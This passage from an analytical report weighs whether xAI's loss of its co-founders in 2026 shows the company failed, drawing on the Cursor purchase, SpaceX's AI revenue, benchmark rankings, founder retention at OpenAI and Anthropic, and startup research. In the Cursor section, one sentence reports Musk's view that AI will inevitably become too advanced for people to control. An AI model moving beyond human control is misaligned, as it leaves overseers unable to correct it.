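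Buying Cursor gave xAI a team, a working product and the product's users. But xAI had been able to use Cursor's data since April and had already hired two Cursor engineers in the spring, so much of what the purchase added in August was control of the team. This partly supports LeCun's claim about hiring, because a laboratory that could hire the engineers it wanted one at a time would have less reason to pay $60 billion for a whole company.

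It supports him only partly, because most employees of a purchased company didn't choose to join the buyer and only decide whether to stay. According to The Information, Cursor's staff greeted the June announcement with rocket emojis, and 45 of them left between April and late August, though hiring more than replaced them. Some turnover is normal at a company whose employees are about to become rich, and 45 departures over four months don't suggest a revolt. By August, there was no obvious sign at Cursor that Musk's reputation was driving good engineers away.

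Pearl says that Cursor's staff were under some pressure to visit SpaceX's offices and read a book about the company's early days. Musk reportedly said that AI would certainly become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it first.

### Disorder in July and layoffs in November

Between the two Grok releases, Bloomberg published an unflattering report on how xAI was run, which *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) recounts. According to the report, Musk had brought in trusted executives from Starlink to steady the company, whose leaders and priorities kept changing. Much of the staff concentrated on catching up with Claude. Teams treated each major Anthropic release as the target for Grok, and some internal chat channels had Claude in their names.

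The former employees who spoke to The Verge in February had also complained of infighting among the leaders and imitation of rivals. The rebuilding had evidently fixed neither by July. But xAI released its two best models that July and August, so the disorder can't have been as damaging as it sounds. Imitation may even have helped, because a team that knows which product it has to match doesn't need to argue about direction. It is a poor way to get ahead of Anthropic, though, and it would bother the kind of researcher LeCun had in mind. Despite a headline about chaos, Elmarhar concludes that none of this means xAI is failing.

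Over about a week in November, SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. The Information reports that this was most of the team. The layoffs show how far Musk's plans had moved since February, not that people were unwilling to work for him. Macrohard had become a joint project with Tesla, and Imagine had lost most of its staff, which left the chatbot and coding, where Anthropic and OpenAI make their money.

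Zhang and other Imagine researchers left early in the year, which might have weakened the product so much that it was no longer worth keeping at that size, or Musk might have wanted the computing power for something more profitable. Either way, xAI weakened its position in a field where Grok had offered something the Intelligence Index doesn't measure.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026. The segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", still combines X, Grok and the computer leases in its accounts, and has included Cursor since August.

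| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI segment, revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| AI segment, loss | $2.47 billion | $1.26 billion | — |
| AI segment, capital spending | $7.72 billion | $15.8 billion | — |
| All of SpaceX, capital spending | About $10 billion | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

The third-quarter figures come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), which reports that AI revenue had overtaken Starlink's. The second-quarter loss comes from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and that quarter's capital spending comes from Fortune (2026).

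Grok's share of this growth was probably small. Anthropic's full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter was about half of the segment's revenue from July to September. The other half came from X, Cursor from mid-August, whatever reduced fee Google was paying before October, and Grok's subscribers and business customers. Grok's sales may have risen after July, but the accounts are not enough to confirm it.

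The segment may also have started to make money. SpaceX had an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, and Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of it, so rockets and AI together earned about $420 million. A similar subtraction for the second quarter shows that the rocket business lost nearly $600 million. If it lost about as much in the third quarter, the AI segment made roughly $1 billion. The estimate is rough, but the change over two quarters, from a $2.47 billion loss, is so large that the segment's results almost certainly improved.

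A profit that depends on rent is consistent with what LeCun said about AI companies' losses and about the leases. But it undermines the idea that xAI failed as a business, unless success requires achieving what the company originally set out to do.

SpaceX was spending money faster than it came in. It expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the third quarter's figure, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That would take the year's total above $80 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion analysts had expected. The $75 billion SpaceX raised in June would cover about two quarters of spending at the new rate. SpaceX still had about $100 billion in cash and securities in August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), so it was in no immediate danger. Analysts expected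 its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

Investors reacted badly to this at first. By early August the shares had fallen by about half from their June peak of $211, to well below the $135 public offering price. That made xAI's share awards less attractive to recruits, since a researcher who joined in mid-June and received shares at the market price had lost a lot of money on paper by August. The price then recovered somewhat. Gerut estimates that Musk's plan to give a share to each of about 72 million American children would cost $10.5 billion, which implies a price of roughly $146 in October.

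### xAI's standing in December 2026

Musk had promised in June that xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. For a while, the version numbers advanced at that pace. Mathrubhumi's *എ.ഐ. മെല്ലെപ്പോക്കിൽ യു ടേൺ* (2026) reported on 20 September that he was announcing Grok 4.8, days after he had supported a call from Anthropic to slow AI development.

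By December the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. In August, Grok 4.6 had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for second place, one point behind Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had since released a new generation of models and Anthropic had improved Fable, so xAI had probably fallen out of second place.

How far xAI had fallen is much less certain. The August score is for Grok 4.6, so it doesn't measure Grok 4.8 or rival models that did not yet exist. xAI gained 23 points between June and August, and it could have gained many more by December while remaining slightly behind three competitors that were also improving. That position would be very different from the one in June. It would also fit LeCun's forecast poorly, since a laboratory that stays a few months behind the best is still competing.

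The largest part of Musk's plan to close the remaining gap was to add computing capacity. According to 金融界, SpaceX said in October that it was confident of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and that it had set up a committee with Tesla to discuss a merger. xAI could move back up quickly if computing power decides which company leads. LeCun believes that having the best researchers matters more, and if he is right, much of the new capacity may end up serving Anthropic and Google.

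## Whether losing its founders shows that an AI company has failed

LeCun called xAI a failure "because" its founding team had gone. He may have meant that the departures were a sign that something had gone wrong at xAI, or that the departures themselves damaged the company. He probably meant some of both, since he also said that Musk would struggle to replace the people he had lost.

If the exits caused xAI's problems, its work should have got worse after them, most of all in the teams that lost their leaders. If people left because xAI was already falling behind, the poor results should have come before the exits. Something else could have caused both the exits and the poor results, such as Musk's management, the merger with SpaceX or the coming share sale. In that case, similar exits should appear wherever that cause was present, even at companies that were doing well.

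### Which came first at xAI

Musk was already unhappy with xAI's coding product when Dai and Zhang left, and the Financial Times reported that Zhang had taken the blame for it. In February, Nolan cited a report that Musk was also frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbots that people were using less than he had expected.

Macrohard is the project that the exits are most likely to have damaged. Business Insider reports that several of its leaders left and that it stalled. But Pohlen had been in charge for only sixteen days, so his exit is unlikely to have stalled a healthy project. Losing its earlier leaders may have done more harm.

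By August, Grok matched OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index, which makes it hard to believe that the exits had crippled xAI's research. But the founders had probably prepared some of the work behind that result, so the damage could have been slow to appear. Such a delay could explain xAI's probable slip by December, but its rivals' new models could explain it equally well.

The timing supports the merger as an explanation for the departures, since seven of the eleven co-founders left in the eight weeks after SpaceX bought xAI. But a coming share sale also gives people a reason to stay, and companies usually try to keep their best people until it is over. The founders' new SpaceX shares may have made leaving affordable without being the reason anyone left.

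Musk's management is a more plausible common cause, because executives have left his other companies too. The Next Web points out that Twitter lost most of its senior leaders and about 80 percent of its staff within months of his buying it, and that Tesla's senior ranks have also thinned. If executives leave Musk's successful companies as well as his troubled ones, their departures are a weak sign of trouble. The departures from xAI are still some evidence of it, since Nolan and Business Insider both found them unusual in scale or speed.

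Probably Grok lagged, Musk stepped in, and the way he did it drove people out, including some he wanted to leave. If so, the departures were a fair sign that xAI was in trouble in early 2026, but they did not predict well how it would do afterwards.

### The case that the exits matter

Business Insider interviewed three outside experts soon after Nordeen left, and all of them thought the exits were serious. Charles Elson, the governance expert, called mass departures of founding leaders "a negative signal". He thought that even if Musk had fired them, the control he might gain would not make up for the lost talent, because a firm rests on "the intellectual capital of those who put it together" and not on its equipment or patents.

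Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, said that the AI talent at the top of xAI was "probably the most valuable part" of the company. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expected many people to think that Musk always does this and "things still work". He doubted that it would work in AI, where so few people have the skills.

Those few people also have other offers. The Next Web says Meta has reportedly offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years to keep its top AI researchers. Anyone who can earn that much doesn't have to work for a boss they dislike, and The Next Web argues that this is why Musk's methods have worked better for rockets and cars than for research. It concludes that money can't restore a research culture after the people who created it leave.

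The pay figure can also be used against Nary's argument. At $300 million each, eleven researchers would cost $3.3 billion over four years, less than half of what SpaceX's AI segment spent on data centers and chips in the first quarter of 2026. One good idea about training can be worth far more than its inventor's salary, and eleven newcomers would need time to work together as well as the old team did. But xAI could easily afford to replace its founders if enough good people were willing to come.

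Elson's remark about equipment soon proved a poor description of xAI's business. Within three months, Anthropic and Google had agreed to pay SpaceX about $26 billion a year to use its equipment, although all eleven co-founders had left. His view is more accurate about what it takes to build the best models, since both customers were using the chips to run better laboratories than xAI's. Nary cautioned that "the same rules don't always apply to a Musk company".

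### Stored knowledge and the example of Tesla

Musk's argument that some people suit only the early stage of a company has some support in research on startups. Researchers ask whether a startup's success depends more on its founders (the "jockey") or on the business itself (the "horse"). *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) presents the case for the business before arguing against it. The paper cites a study of 50 venture-backed firms whose core ideas changed much less than their founding teams did. On this view, once the founders have developed an idea far enough, outsiders with better skills for running a large company can take over.

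At xAI the horse would be the code, the training data, the unfinished models and the hundreds of people who knew how to work with them. Most of that stayed when the founders left. Choi and colleagues expect a departure to do less harm where knowledge is easy to write down and pass on, as much of it is in AI work. But engineers rarely write as much about failed experiments, and someone who remembers them can save a laboratory from repeating an expensive mistake. Musk also can't rely heavily on the argument that xAI kept most of its work, because that work is useful only if it is good, and he says the first team built xAI badly.

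Musk's preferred precedent is Tesla. Business Insider recounts that in 2008 he ousted Martin Eberhard, a co-founder and former chief executive, and that another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, followed Eberhard out. Tesla had two more chief executives before Musk took the job himself, and it eventually became the most valuable car company in the world. An engineer from those years remembered Musk coming to people's desks every week to ask them to explain their work, and firing those who failed to convince him. The audits at xAI in March 2026 sound much like those visits.

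Tesla shows that a company can lose founders under Musk and still succeed. It doesn't show how often that happens, since nobody uses a company that lost its founders and went bankrupt as a model. Tesla also had few competitors in electric cars, as Business Insider notes, so it could spend years rebuilding without losing customers to rivals.

xAI has no such protection. In August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory all had models within two points of Grok 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, and Google was competing too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June and warned that even this lead could be fleeting, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. If xAI took as long over its repairs as Tesla did, it would be several generations of models behind, and its researchers could find work at any of these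 companies in the meantime.

In other respects xAI was better placed than Tesla. Tesla was short of cash when it went public in 2010, while xAI could draw on SpaceX's money. Strong rivals also help a company that is behind, because it can copy what works, as xAI's teams did with Claude. Axios doubts that one company will take the whole AI market. If that is right, xAI could spend a year rebuilding and still find customers.

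### Founders at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Llama authors at Meta

The usual count of OpenAI's founders includes Sam Altman, its chief executive, so a fair comparison has to count Musk at xAI as well.

| Company | Started | Founders, including the chief executive | Still there | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 11 | 2 or 3 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 7 or 8 | Probably at least 7 | October 2026 |
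| xAI | 2023 | 12 | 1 | End of March 2026 |

OpenAI is the best counterexample to LeCun's reasoning. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of its eleven founders remained by August 2024, and one of those, Greg Brockman, was on sabbatical. The company has stayed at the frontier since. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted two remaining founders in April 2026, Altman and Brockman. That count leaves out Wojciech Zaremba, whom Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, describes as making the case for a $25 billion program on "AI resilience" at the OpenAI Foundation, the organization's nonprofit side. Zaremba writes on the Foundation's behalf in *Resilience in the age of AI*, so whether he has left depends on whether the Foundation counts as OpenAI.

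xAI lost eleven founders in about three years, eight of them in under ten weeks, while OpenAI took nearly nine years to lose eight. OpenAI's losses were not evenly spread, with several founders, including Musk, gone by 2018, long before ChatGPT. But it never lost all of them, and those who stayed still had real authority. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Only Musk was left at xAI, and he had several other companies to run.

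Whether the rest of the staff stay also matters. Sherwood News found in 2024 that overall turnover at OpenAI was strikingly low even as its leaders left. Within months, xAI lost more than 50 of the people who worked on Grok, so it had fewer experienced people to teach new staff.

The departures did hurt OpenAI in another way, because some of the people who left helped build a competitor. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, later joined Anthropic. Losing people to a competitor can hurt a company even if it keeps making excellent models. xAI has mostly avoided this so far.

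Anthropic has kept its founders far better than either. Its October 2026 share prospectus gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six other people 50.1 percent of the votes through a company called Founder LLC, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the group leaves out Mann, though Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder. His absence doesn't prove that he has left the company. The other seven have presumably stayed, since a trust takes control once enough of the founders leave, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

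In mid-2026, Anthropic was in the lead and had kept nearly all its founders. OpenAI came next and had kept a few, while xAI trailed them both and had kept only Musk. This pattern fits LeCun's judgment, but there are only six ways to rank three companies, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six by chance.

Success also gives founders a reason to stay. Anthropic's founders hold shares in a company whose value has risen sharply, and they would probably give up their part in controlling it if they left. xAI's founders had no comparable control to lose, since Musk controlled SpaceX. Anthropic's record may therefore be evidence that founders stay where they are doing well and have a say, which is a different claim from LeCun's.

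LeCun's own career includes another case. Most of the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Meta's first Llama model have since left Meta, and two of them helped found the French AI company Mistral. The parallel with xAI is loose, because these researchers did not found Meta and it had many others. But if a laboratory has failed once its original team leaves, LeCun's description would also fit work he oversaw at Meta.

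### Studies of young firms that lost founders

Economists have much larger samples than three AI companies, but they also have trouble separating cause from effect. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 venture-backed American firms that started between 1995 and 2008. About 15 percent replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, those firms were less likely to go public or find a good buyer, but that may only be because investors replace founders when a firm is already in trouble.

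To get around this, Ewens and Marx used legal changes in 14 states that made it easier or harder to enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Where enforcement became weaker, investors could hire outside executives more easily and replaced more founders, for a reason unrelated to how a particular firm was doing. When they looked only at the replacements that these changes explained, the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a successful sale or listing more likely. The effect was larger when the old founder left the company altogether.

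Ewens and Marx provide the best academic support for what Musk did, but they mostly measured the effect of investors replacing a founder with a more experienced executive. At xAI, Musk stayed in charge and nearly all his co-founders left. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found a more mixed result among 4,172 Danish startups. Those that replaced a founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster.

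Unexpected deaths offer another way around the problem, because a company's poor sales don't cause them. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) identified about 25,000 American startups that had lost one member of their first-year team to a death at 60 or younger. It matched each with a similar firm that had no such death, based on industry, state, firm age, team size and other characteristics, and compared how the two groups performed over the following years.

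The death of an early employee who was not a founder cut both revenue and employment by about 6 percent, and the firms had not recovered ten years later. When a founder died, the firm was about 26 percent more likely to close within a year. Among firms that survived, a founder's death reduced employment by 6.9 percent, and an early employee's death reduced it by 3.5 percent. Firms that lost an employee hired in the second year recovered within two or three years. The lasting harm therefore seems to come from losing people who were there when the firm worked out how to do things.

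The economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide report much larger effects in Norway. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), they studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that sales at the larger startups fell by about 60 percent on average. To check whether the sudden change of leader was to blame, they compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Both kinds of death disrupt a firm, but the founders' deaths did much more harm.

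Becker and Hvide defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10 percent of the firm when it began. Musk surely would have qualified, but few if any of his eleven co-founders would have. Becker and Hvide's result is therefore more relevant to what might happen if xAI lost Musk than to the departures of his co-founders.

The firms in these studies were also small. The Norwegian ones had an average of two employees in their first year, according to a University of Warwick description of an earlier version of the research. Those in the American study had an average of 15.5 when the death occurred, so 6 percent of employment was about one job. xAI had more than 1,000 employees in early 2026, and the study doesn't show whether a company of that size would lose one job or 60 after losing one early member. It also excluded firms with more than one such death in their first six years, so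 it has no example of a firm losing its whole founding team.

Resignations could affect xAI less or more than founders' deaths would. Founders who resign can explain their work before they go, and a few of xAI's seem to have left on good terms, but they can also start a rival or hire away their old colleagues. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) studies a situation closer to the AI labor market, in which a local business policy gave senior managers at young British firms better opportunities elsewhere. The firms that lost managers did significantly worse, which suggests that good replacements were hard to find.

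The studies conflict less than they seem to. Replacing a founder appears to help when the owners choose the timing and have someone better ready, while losing one at random appears to hurt. Musk chose some of the exits from xAI, and he had Chaplot available to run pretraining. But Yang left because of illness, and Babuschkin, as far as anyone knows, left by his own choice to start a firm.

xAI's money sets it furthest apart from the companies in this research. A firm of fifteen people that loses its best engineer cannot spend $60 billion on another company's engineers, as SpaceX did with Cursor. That should make xAI's losses easier to repair, though it may not stop the remaining staff from leaving. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that staff turnover rises significantly after a founder's death. The effect was stronger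 in older and larger startups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for a long time. Some of the 50 or more people who left the Grok teams that spring may have gone for the same reason, but their number includes people whom xAI fired.
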